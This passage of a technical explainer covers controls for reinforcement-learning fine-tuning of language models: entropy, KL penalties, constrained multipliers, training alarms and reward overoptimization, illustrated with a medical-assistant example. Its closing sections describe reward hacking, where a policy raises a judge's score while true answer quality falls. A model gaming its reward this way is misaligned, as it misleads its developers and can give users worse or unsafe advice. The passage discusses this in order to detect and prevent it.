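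| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Training reinforces it | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Training discourages it | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A token typically counts as likely if −ln *p* is less than the entropy. In the example, −ln *p* is 0.36 for "call" and 1.61 for "see", so reinforcing "call" lowers the entropy and reinforcing "see" raises it.

Policies normally lose some entropy as they learn. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that performance follows the curve −*a*e^*H* + *b*, where *H* is entropy and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Performance therefore improves as entropy falls, but can't exceed *b* − *a*, which it reaches at zero entropy. A policy may stop improving early in training if it loses its entropy too quickly.

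### Verma's five attempts to control entropy

Verma tried most of the common controls in turn across five versions of a Wikipedia-search agent. The first version had no control. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, its rollouts became alike, and it stopped learning.

The second and third versions added an entropy bonus, equal to the entropy times a fixed coefficient, to the training objective. With a large coefficient, the policy earned the bonus by spreading its probability over so many tokens that its text became incoherent. A smaller coefficient didn't hold entropy steady either, though Verma's summaries differ on whether entropy then collapsed or exploded more slowly. Verma explains that the downward pressure on entropy changes during training, so a coefficient that balances it at step 50 may be too weak or too strong later.

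The fourth version raised the upper clipping limit. GRPO's clip normally removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.2 times its value when the policy wrote the rollouts. A token at 1% can therefore gain only 0.2 percentage points, while one at 70% can gain 14. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, raised the limit so that the probabilities of good but unlikely tokens could grow faster. With a limit of 1.28, the 1% token can reach 1.28%. In Verma's run, this delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. That may be partly because a higher limit also lets the probabilities of already likely tokens grow further, a weakness Chen and colleagues point out.

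The fifth version added Clip-Cov, which finds the tokens that lower entropy most. It multiplies how far a token's probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. A high product means the update would reinforce a likely token or discourage an unlikely one, and both lower entropy. Verma's run left a fraction of these high-scoring tokens out of each update, with the setting at 0.02%. Entropy fluctuated, reached about 0.73, then declined slowly to about 0.64 by step 750.

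This is a real recovery, but it is hard to say how much of it came from Clip-Cov, because the fifth version also used the wider clipping limit and a gated reward. In a separate run without Clip-Cov, entropy also stayed high, though accuracy rose and fell repeatedly. Verma reports accuracy gains of 8.4 and 5.6 points on two sets of questions between steps 500 and 750. Each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three and two more correct answers.

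### EntroPIC: steering entropy towards a target

A fixed entropy bonus doesn't adjust when entropy changes. In *EntroPIC*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure entropy at every update and use it to set the weights of positive samples (rollouts with a positive advantage) and negative ones. They prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, training only on positive samples lowers entropy and training only on negative samples raises it.

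Their method is proportional–integral control, a standard technique in engineering. At update *t*, it calculates

$$\alpha_t = K_p\,(H_t - H^*) + K_i\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}(H_k - H^*)$$

where *H*\* is the target entropy. The proportional term is the current gap from the target, multiplied by *K*_p. The integral term is the sum of all earlier gaps, multiplied by *K*_i. Positive samples get a weight of 1 + α and negative samples a weight of 1 − α. EntroPIC changes the weights only for tokens with a probability above 95%, since these affect entropy most.

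The experiments used a target of 0.1, with *K*_p = 1 and *K*_i = 0.01. Suppose entropy is 0.06, 0.08 and 0.11 at the first three updates.

| Update | Entropy | Proportional term | Integral term | α | Weight on positive samples | Weight on negative samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.0400 | 0.960 | 1.040 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.0004 | −0.0204 | 0.980 | 1.020 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.0006 | 0.0094 | 1.009 | 0.991 |

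Entropy is too low at the first two updates, so negative samples get more weight. By the third it is slightly too high, so positive samples get more weight. The integral term has little effect here, but it grows if a gap persists. After 500 updates at 0.08, it would be −0.10, five times the proportional term.

Yang and colleagues show that the proportional term is enough if every update uses fresh rollouts from the current policy. If training reuses rollouts for several updates, the proportional term alone leaves a lasting gap, and only the integral term closes it.

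Their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model support this. With reused rollouts, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 49.3% for GRPO, 52.2% with EntroPIC's proportional term alone and 54.7% with both its terms. With fresh rollouts, GRPO reached 55.2% and EntroPIC 58.7%. Switching to fresh rollouts therefore improved GRPO slightly more than adding both terms did. Another method, AEC, kept entropy above the target rather than at it and reached 56.9%, so avoiding entropy collapse may account for a good part of EntroPIC's gain.

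The main drawback is that someone must choose the target, and no single value suits every task. EntroPIC's target of 0.1 is lower than the 0.188 at which Verma's first run started to collapse. Verma warns against comparing entropy values across tasks for this reason. The proof also assumes right-or-wrong rewards, so a designer who uses a judge's graded scores should check that the weights still change entropy as expected.

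### Planned entropy schedules

Chen and colleagues change entropy according to a plan instead of holding it at one level. They raise it by widening the upper clipping limit for unlikely tokens and narrowing it for likely ones. To lower entropy, they make the same kind of change to the lower limit, which lets training discourage unlikely tokens more. They tested three schedules:

- *increase, then decrease*, with each phase taking half of the run
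- *decrease, increase, decrease*, which lets entropy fall at first and raises it before it collapses
- *oscillating decay*, which raises entropy whenever it falls to 20% of its starting value and lowers it again at an upper limit that shrinks during the run

The table gives each method's average over the paper's six mathematics benchmarks. Both models have 7 billion parameters, but one specializes in mathematics and the other is a general model.

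| Method | Mathematics model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| Entropy bonus | 50.4% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| Wider upper clipping | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Increase, then decrease | 56.1% | 47.4% |
| Decrease, increase, decrease | 53.9% | 47.9% |
| Oscillating decay | 55.1% | 48.4% |

The entropy bonus did slightly worse than no control on both models, which fits Verma's experience. Clip-Cov helped one model and hurt the other. The schedules clearly helped the mathematics model, but on the general model the best one beat simply widening the clipping range by only 0.6 points.

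The paper recommends raising entropy first for models already fine-tuned on examples, and lowering it first for base models whose entropy is already high. It suggests oscillation for long runs. The results support these recommendations only loosely, since oscillation did best on the general model. The increase-then-decrease schedule also did best on a third model, Phi-4-14B, where it averaged 56.4%, compared with 52.6% for GRPO.

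Policies trained on these schedules earned less reward than the others early in training but overtook them later, so a designer who stopped the run early would get a worse policy.

### Penalties on KL divergence

KL divergence from the starting model rises as the policy learns, because any move away from the starting probabilities increases it. The usual control is a penalty with a fixed coefficient, β, but a strong penalty also prevents useful changes. Suppose the starting model advises calling an ambulance in 1% of its answers, and those answers earn one point more reward than any others. If training fully optimizes the reward minus the penalty, applied to each whole response, the share of ambulance answers rises to only 2.7% with β = 1, compared with 60% with β = 0.2 and nearly 100% with β = 0.04.

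An adaptive penalty changes β to keep the divergence near a target. In a rule that OpenAI researchers used in 2019 to train on human preferences, the relative gap from the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2, determines the change:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + 0.1\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}^*}{\text{KL}^*},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)\right)$$

If the target KL\* is 10 and the measured divergence is 15, the relative gap is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 9, β falls by 1%. The designer therefore has to guess how far a good policy should move from the starting model, instead of guessing β.

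Some recent recipes, including DAPO, have no KL penalty. DAPO's developers argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and time needed to run the reference model on every rollout. A rule-based reward, such as an answer match, stays reliable however far the model moves.

That last argument is much weaker when a judge or preference model supplies the reward, because its scores may become less reliable as the policy's answers change. A small penalty is therefore a sensible default for hard-to-verify qualities. Verma recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 and says that with a lower one, the divergence and the reward can both rise over 100 to 300 steps while scores on separate test questions fall.

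Verma also recommends subtracting the penalty from the reward, using the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If the probability of "ambulance" has risen from 0.4 to 0.8, the logarithm is 0.69, and a coefficient of 0.001 makes the penalty on that token about 0.0007. The more common choice is to put Shao and colleagues' estimate, *x* − ln *x* − 1, directly into the training objective, but differentiating it gives a biased gradient.

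### Healthy metrics and wrong answers

All of these controls can work while the policy learns nothing. Verma also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. The sixth version stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model still didn't get better at fixing bugs. Verma concludes that the bugs were too hard for a model of that size.

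A worrying value of the metric can also be harmless. In another of Verma's experiments, one training method had lower entropy than ordinary GRPO but roughly four times the accuracy, because the policy had concentrated its probability on better answers.

Metrics tied to the task can be more informative. In some of Verma's failed search runs, the number of search-and-read steps per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. But such a rise shows only that the policy's behaviour has changed, and someone still has to check whether its answers are worse.

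Suppose four rollouts advise the patient with chest pain to take an antacid, lie down, have a warm drink or go for a short walk, and none advises calling an ambulance. All three metrics can still look fine. Each answer is 60 tokens long, well within the budget. The advice varies, so entropy is probably high enough. If the starting model gave similar advice, KL divergence from it is close to zero.

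## Keeping several training metrics within limits at once

A run usually needs several of these controls together, and a control on one metric can push another out of range. A length penalty, for example, may shorten the chest-pain answer by removing the warning not to drive. A designer can plan for such side effects in six steps:

1. List the metrics that the run can log.
2. Sort them into goals, limits and alarms.
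3. Set the limits from a pilot run.
4. Assign each limit a setting that can move it.
5. Adjust those settings slowly.
6. Decide in advance what gives way when limits conflict.

### Goals, limits and alarms

A goal is a metric that training should improve as much as possible. A limit is a metric that only has to stay within a threshold. For example, if one answer in ten may run long, there is little point in training the policy until only one in fifty does, and the extra pressure could reduce quality elsewhere. An alarm is a metric that no setting controls during the run. When it crosses its threshold, a person pauses training and finds out why.

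A plan for the medical assistant might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Metric | Role | Line | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | Goal | None | The policy update |
| Share of overlong answers | Limit | At most 10% | A penalty in the reward |
| Share of answers missing a safety warning | Limit | At most 5% | A penalty in the reward |
| Entropy | Limit | At least half its starting value | Clipping limits or an entropy bonus |
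| KL divergence | Limit | At most its value at the pilot run's best checkpoint | The KL coefficient |
| Size of the updates, spread of scores within groups | Alarm | Set from the pilot run | A person investigates |

Researchers have to choose which metrics to optimize and which to keep within limits. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models on school mathematics with short answers as the goal and correctness as a limit, so that the policy couldn't shorten its answers by getting them wrong. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, made closeness to the starting model the goal and set target values for the rewards, because raising a proxy reward helps only up to a point.

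### Setting limits from a pilot run

Moskovitz and colleagues also showed how to find that point. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply, allowing for synonyms, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They first trained on each reward alone and tracked a separate evaluation score. Both times, the evaluation score rose, then fell while the reward kept rising. They call the point where the evaluation score peaked a proxy point.

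The best combination of the two rewards differed from their separate proxy points because the rewards are correlated. Limits based on this combination worked better than limits found for each reward separately. Moving the limits up or down by 10% made the results worse.

The training method that held both rewards at these limits had the best final evaluation score. It also stayed more stable than a fixed weighting when the researchers trained for three times as long. However, the researchers chose this evaluation score, an average of six automatic measures, because it falls when either reward goes too high. The experiment therefore shows that limits help when a reward is known to mislead, but not how often that happens with human readers.

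A designer can use this method without complicated fitting by running the pilot without penalties, having trusted graders score several checkpoints, and taking every limit from the checkpoint they score highest. Because one policy has already met all these limits, they are achievable together, which isn't guaranteed for limits taken from different checkpoints.

Entropy needs a relative limit because a value that is normal on one task may indicate collapse on another. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) sets its target entropy as a fraction of the starting policy's entropy.

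When a judge measures a metric that has a limit, its errors change the limit that is enforced. If the judge misses half of the answers that lack a warning, it will report a rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. If it wrongly flags 6% of good answers, a 5% limit is impossible to meet, even for a policy that produces only good answers. The designer should measure both error rates for each metric before setting its limit.

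### Matching each limit to a setting

Length and missing warnings can be measured for each answer. Some answers in a group break a limit and others don't, so a penalty in the reward changes their advantages.

Entropy and KL divergence are properties of the policy, so they need settings outside the ordinary reward. Subtracting a batch's KL divergence from the reward of every rollout in it would lower each score by the same amount, and GRPO would cancel that out. KL divergence is a partial exception because a designer can subtract a token-by-token version of it from the reward, as Moskovitz and colleagues do in their baseline. Even then, the designer controls it by adjusting its coefficient, β.

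The designer can control entropy by adjusting an entropy bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a rule that applies the bonus only while entropy is below a floor. At each step, the bonus coefficient rises by a fixed amount if entropy is too low and falls by the same amount otherwise. With a floor of 0.20 and an increment of 0.001, ten steps below the floor would raise the coefficient by 0.01, whether entropy was 0.19 or 0.05.

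The designer can raise entropy by widening the upper clipping limit or by tightening the lower one. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the second method works because clipping at the lower limit raises entropy.

Each setting should control only one metric. If the same coefficient had to keep entropy high enough and KL divergence low enough, there might be no value that did both.

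### Deriving the multiplier

For limits on single answers, the standard method starts from a constrained objective. Let *J*_R be the policy's average reward, and let *J*_k be the share of its answers that break limit *k*, which must be no more than *d*_k:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

An optimizer that only follows a score can't handle "subject to" directly. The usual solution, called a Lagrangian, turns each limit into a penalty with its own multiplier, λ:

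$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[\, J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_k(\pi) - d_k\big) \Big]$$

The optimization maximizes the bracket over policies and minimizes it over the multipliers. If a policy breaks a limit, the difference *J*_k − *d*_k is positive, so raising λ_k lowers the bracket without bound. If the policy stays below the limit, the difference is negative, and the bracket is smallest when λ_k is zero, which removes the penalty. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that keep every limit.

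The slope of the bracket with respect to λ_k is −(*J*_k − *d*_k). Taking a small step downhill, and never going below zero, gives the update

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d_k)\big\}$$

where η is the step size. In the policy's own update, a rollout that breaks limit *k* loses λ_k from its reward. The λ_k*d*_k part is the same for every rollout, so it cancels.

The adaptive rule for the KL coefficient β works in nearly the same way. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that β behaves like a Lagrange multiplier for a constraint whose limit is the target divergence.

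### A worked case with two limits

Suppose the medical assistant's multipliers start at zero with a step size of 2. The table shows three batches.

| Batch | Overlong (limit 10%) | Length multiplier afterwards | No warning (limit 5%) | Warning multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 | 5% | 0 + 2 × 0 = 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.60 | 9% | 0 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |
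| 3 | 8% | 0.60 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.56 | 12% | 0.08 + 2 × 0.07 = 0.22 |

Length is within its limit by the third batch, but the share of answers without a warning has more than doubled. Three typical answers to the chest-pain question show how this can happen. The table gives each answer's rubric score and its reward after subtracting the penalties in force.

| Answer | Rubric score | After batch 1 | After batch 2 | After batch 3 |
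|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: overlong, with the warning | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| P: short, no warning | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Q: short, with the warning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

N has the highest rubric score. Once the length penalty applies, P has the highest reward, so training teaches the policy to save space by leaving out the warning. The penalties eventually give Q, the right answer, the highest reward, but not until the warning multiplier reaches 0.22. Before that, there is a period in which the policy learns to give unsafe answers.

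A designer can shorten that period by starting the warning multiplier above zero. If it started at 0.2, P would score 0.50 after the first batch and Q would already score higher.

The multipliers can promote Q only if the policy sometimes writes an answer like it. If every rollout is an N or a P, the two penalties can only push the policy back and forth between N and P. If every rollout for a prompt lacks the warning, the penalty lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the advantages don't change however high the multiplier goes. In that case, the policy needs examples of short answers with warnings before reinforcement learning can favour them.

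### Why the updates should be slow

A step size of 2 makes the arithmetic easy to follow but is too large for real training. If the true rate is 5%, the rate measured in a batch of 64 independent answers has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. With a step size of 2, that noise alone typically moves the multiplier by 0.05 per batch. A step size of 0.1 would reduce this to 0.003, and averaging the rate over several batches would reduce it further.

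The policy also responds to a penalty with a delay, so a multiplier that rises quickly will overshoot before the answers change. It then takes time to come down. If the share of overlong answers stayed at 8% in the example, the length multiplier would take another 14 batches to fall from 0.56 to zero.

The theory guarantees only that the policy and the multipliers settle down on average over the run, and Moskovitz and colleagues saw both multipliers and rewards oscillate widely in one run. They used a smooth function to keep each multiplier between 0 and 1. They also nearly switched off the optimizer's momentum, which carries earlier changes forward, because otherwise a multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met the limit.

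### Why the order of normalization changes the multipliers

GRPO adds another complication. If the designer subtracts the penalties first and then divides by the group's standard deviation, each multiplier also depends on all the others. Girgis and colleagues, most of them at the Canadian research institute Mila, show that the effective weight on signal *k* is then

$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

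where σ_k is the standard deviation of that signal within the group and σ_S is the standard deviation of the total. This is the effect that distorts ordinary weighted sums, but it does more damage here because σ_S changes whenever any multiplier does.

Suppose the rubric score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two penalties each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the three are uncorrelated. The rubric's weight stays at 1 and the warning multiplier at 0.2, while the length multiplier doubles.

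| | Length multiplier 0.4 | Length multiplier 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective weight of the rubric score | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Effective weight of length | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Effective weight of the warning | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Doubling the length multiplier raises its effective weight by only 15% but cuts the effective weight of the warning by 42%. The designer would see the safety limit start to fail even though the warning multiplier had not changed.

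Constrained GRPO standardizes the reward and each penalty separately and then combines them using the multipliers, much as GDPO does with fixed weights. Each penalty's effective weight then equals its multiplier. The multipliers and the reward's weight add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the others, but by a known amount.

This fix changes what a multiplier means. In a group of N, P and Q, separate standardization stretches the gaps of 0.1 in rubric score into gaps of 1. With multipliers of 0.56 and 0.22 and a weight of 1 on the rubric, N would again come first, with an advantage of 0.48, and Q would come last, with −0.55. The multipliers would have to rise above about 1.15 and 0.58 before Q led. They can still reach those values, because they keep rising while the policy breaks the limits, but a designer can't copy multiplier values from one method to the other. Girgis and colleagues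 acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective.

As with any score standardized this way, a rare violation also gets a larger penalty than a common one.

### Three experiments with Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues first used a simple simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limit on each violation rate was 1%. When they summed the signals before normalizing, both rates fell almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, and the results varied more between runs. When they standardized each signal separately, the rates rose towards 1% and the agent performed better on its main task. A limit permits some violations, so a policy that avoids nearly all of them may be giving up reward unnecessarily.

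The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a simulated car. The main reward covered progress and comfort, and the limits allowed at most 1% of plans to cause a collision, leave the drivable area or go the wrong way. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1. These results are for recorded real scenes.

| Training | Overall score | Stays in drivable area | No at-fault collision |
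|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 95.3% |
| Any violation sets the reward to zero | 0.612 | 80.0% | 89.7% |
| Fixed weights, separate standardization | 0.623 | 76.5% | 93.2% |
| Multipliers, signals summed first | 0.743 | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Multipliers, separate standardization | 0.774 | 92.8% | 95.7% |
| Multipliers with Proximal Policy Optimization | 0.737 | 89.1% | 98.6% |

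Multipliers clearly did better than fixed weights, even weights the researchers had chosen to address the starting model's weaknesses. But no method reached 99% on the drivable area. The test scenes were harder than the training scenes, so a limit that holds during training may not hold afterwards. On a second set of synthetic scenes, the older algorithm with multipliers scored slightly higher than Constrained GRPO, 0.536 against 0.516.

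The training curves also show one limit disturbing another. Compliance with the drivable area improved within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, collisions became more common, and the collision multiplier rose sharply in response. When the researchers summed the signals first, the drivable-area multiplier took nearly all the available weight, but the policy still missed the drivable-area target.

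Setting the reward to zero after any violation worked badly in this experiment, probably because a plan with one fault earned no more than a plan with three. The method can still suit simple requirements. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that is 1 if a response meets its format, length and novelty requirements, and 0 otherwise. This needs no multipliers, but it gives no credit to a response that narrowly misses a requirement.

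Only the third experiment trained a model to write text. It used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The goal was brevity, subject to limits on correctness, format and whole-number answers. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, fixed weights | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
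| Multipliers, signals summed first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |
| Multipliers with Proximal Policy Optimization | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |

The smallest model gives the cleanest comparison because the answers were almost the same length, and Constrained GRPO was 8.3 points more accurate than GDPO. At 7 billion parameters, its answers were twice as long as GDPO's, so part of the 12-point gain probably comes from emphasizing correctness more. The limit was meant to create this emphasis, but a different fixed weight in GDPO might have had the same effect.

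Multipliers don't always protect the harder goal. With a Lagrangian method that Lu and Jiang tested, accuracy still fell from its peak on a Qwen2.5 model. Girgis and colleagues used only limits that programs could check, so nobody has yet shown that Constrained GRPO works when a judge model decides whether an answer breaks a limit.

### When the limits conflict

The multipliers can give some warning that limits conflict. *CAPO* (2026), which uses multipliers to choose instructions for a model without retraining it, gives the standard interpretation. Under ideal conditions, a multiplier settles at zero if its limit doesn't affect the result, and a positive multiplier means its limit is restricting the policy. If two multipliers keep rising together over many batches, the policy probably can't meet both limits, or at least hasn't learned how.

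Another sign of conflict is a negative covariance between the two kinds of violation. If overlong answers usually include the warning and short ones usually lack it, the covariance is negative, and reducing one violation tends to increase the other. Lu and Jiang note that such covariances can change sign during training because they depend on the answers the current policy writes. Checking the covariance only before training is therefore not enough.

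The designer should decide beforehand which limit can be broken if the policy can't meet them all. A simple way is to give the less important limit a lower maximum multiplier. Suppose the length multiplier is capped at 0.5 and the warning multiplier at 1. If the policy never finds an answer like Q, then N's reward can't fall below 0.30, while P's keeps falling as long as too many answers lack the warning. P's reward drops below N's once the warning multiplier passes 0.40, and the policy goes back to long answers that break the length limit but give patients the warning.

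Training also needs a deadline for meeting the limits. Moskovitz and colleagues tried a version of their method that searched for good limits during a single run. It sometimes chose pairs of limits that the policy could not reach, such as a very high word-overlap score with a very low intent score, and wasted most of the run trying to reach them. They fixed this by starting the search near the untrained model's scores and allowing each pair at most an eighth of the training steps. For the medical assistant, the rule might be to raise the token budget if both limits are still unmet after 100 steps.

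### Alarms on the training dashboard

No multiplier will catch a fault that nobody expected. Verma reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and recommends watching five things:

- entropy
- the average reward and its standard deviation
- KL divergence from the reference model
- the gradient norm, which measures the size of the update the optimizer is about to make
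- the share of responses with format errors

Verma suggests acting if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row or if KL divergence passes about 0.5. Verma also recommends automatically capping the gradient norm at 1.0. Because the cap can hide large gradient norms, the dashboard should show the norm before capping.

Verma offers these numbers as starting points, and they need adjusting. The entropy controller EntroPIC holds entropy at 0.1, so a healthy run with that method would keep setting off the first alarm. The KL threshold depends on whether the software reports divergence per token or summed over the answer, since 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over a 200-token answer. A designer can log both metrics during the pilot run and set the alarms outside their normal range.

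Combinations of metrics are more useful than single values, because similar symptoms can need different remedies. Verma's catalogue of failures includes these patterns.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy slides from 0.4 to below 0.05 and a group's answers become identical | The policy has stopped exploring | Widen the upper clipping limit or lower the learning rate |
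| Scores within each group are equal, but the average reward isn't zero | Prompts are too easy or too hard | Change the prompts or use at least 16 rollouts per group |
| The run is stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapses | The learning rate stayed high while entropy fell | Reduce the learning rate gradually during the run |
| Typical length climbs while accuracy stays flat | The averaging method favours long answers | Change the averaging and cap the length |
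| Format errors are common in evaluation but absent in training | The two use different prompt templates | Use the same template for both |

These patterns come from small training runs in which programs checked most of the answers. With a judge model, equal scores are a less reliable sign, because the judge can give identical answers different scores. The designer can have the judge grade one answer several times to see how much its scores vary, and set the alarm just above that level.

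### Training–inference discrepancy

Another metric to monitor is the discrepancy between the two programs that training systems usually run, a fast one to generate rollouts and another to calculate updates. Both use the same model parameters, but small numerical differences lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the training program gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.80 and the generating program gives it 0.78, the ratio is about 1.026. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measure the discrepancy at each step as the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens.

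In the researchers' main experiment, this numerical difference grew from 0.0142 to 0.0266 during the run. That experiment used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In a 7-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, the difference barely changed over the same number of steps, from 0.0106 to 0.0108. The researchers suggest that the two programs may activate different parts of a mixture-of-experts model for the same token, which allows the difference to grow more.

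Their explanation is that anything that systematically changes how much certain tokens count also changes what training optimizes. They tested this by raising the weight of tokens with probabilities below 10% in a stable setup. A 20% increase was enough to make the discrepancy start growing, and larger increases made it grow faster. Random weight changes unrelated to the tokens had no such effect. Because the researchers changed the token weights directly, this is good evidence that the weighting caused the discrepancy to grow.

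Clipping also changes how much tokens count. The discrepancy grew faster with the tighter upper clipping limit of 0.2 than with 0.28, so widening the upper limit seems to help both entropy and the discrepancy, at least in this model. Tightening the lower limit might raise entropy but worsen the discrepancy, though the experiments kept that limit fixed. EntroPIC also reweights tokens by probability, so it would make sense to watch the discrepancy when using it.

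The designer has to respond to this alarm early, because the discrepancy and the distorted objective reinforce each other. Once a run had started to fail, going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse, so the designer also has to change the training method. Reweighting tokens by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities slowed the discrepancy's growth, as did clipping whole responses instead of single tokens.

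### Controlling entropy, length and KL divergence together

There is much less evidence on controlling several policy metrics at once. A limited search of papers from 2026 found none that keeps entropy, length and KL divergence within limits in the same run. LACONIC (Liu et al.) controls only length, while EntroPIC (Yang et al.) and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) control only entropy.

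The closest example is *AP-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reconstruct the speech of people with speech disorders. It combines a minimum for anchor coverage, a measure of the output, with a KL divergence budget in a single Lagrangian. The coverage term has an adaptive multiplier and is standardized separately from the reward, as in Constrained GRPO. The paper proves that this method approximately solves the constrained problem. However, the method doesn't limit entropy or length, and speech reconstruction is very different from medical advice.

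Controls on entropy and KL divergence can conflict even without a length limit. Suppose the starting model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, for an entropy of 0.11. If the designer requires an entropy of at least 0.39, the closest probabilities that qualify are about 90%, 5% and 5%, with a KL divergence of 0.084 from the starting model. With a KL limit of 0.05, no policy could meet both requirements at that position. The entropy control would keep pushing the policy away from the starting model while the KL control pulled it back.

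Setting the entropy floor to a fraction of the starting model's entropy ensures that both limits can be met at once, because the starting model already meets them. Staying within the limits may still lower the reward the policy can reach.

Until someone tests all three together, a cautious designer could add the controls one at a time. The first run might use multipliers for length and warnings with a small fixed KL coefficient. The designer could then add an entropy control, only if entropy falls too far, and finally an adaptive KL coefficient. After each addition, the designer can compare the run with an otherwise identical one that uses fixed settings, and drop the new control if trusted graders don't prefer the answers from the run that uses it.

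## Checking whether a rising reward means rising quality

Suppose the medical assistant's rubric score has risen for 400 steps while length, entropy and KL divergence have stayed within their limits. The answers may still be worse than they were at step 200, because the policy may have raised its score by reward hacking. To find out, the designer has to measure quality in some other way.

### The rise and fall of true quality

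In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully for learned reward models. Using people would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to grade the results.

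The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the score that training was raising kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fits the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model, whose own score is set to zero, and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln *d* = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 0.82 when the divergence is about 7.4. It is down to 0.59 at a divergence of 25, and at about 55 the policy is no better than the starting model.

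Random mistakes in the reward can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true quality on average, so quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the reward. A fall requires another cause, such as mistakes that become more common as the policy changes.

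Larger reward models and more labels gave higher peak gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the peak. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

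How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and *p* is the fraction of those answers relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 0.01, the allowed divergence is about 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and about 9.9 with a million. A hundred times more data raises the ceiling on improvement by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

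Nobody can measure *p* for a real task, and a judge with a rubric has no *M*. The designer of the medical assistant therefore can't use the formula to decide when to stop.

### A procedure for checking a run

The check needs some preparation before training starts:

1. Set aside several hundred prompts that training will never use, and save the starting model's answers to them.
2. At regular intervals, have the current policy answer those prompts. Have the training judge and a reference judge from another model family grade the same answers against the same rubric.
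3. Have a strong judge that doesn't see the rubric compare the policy's answers with the starting model's, in both orders.
4. Have people compare a sample of the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer.
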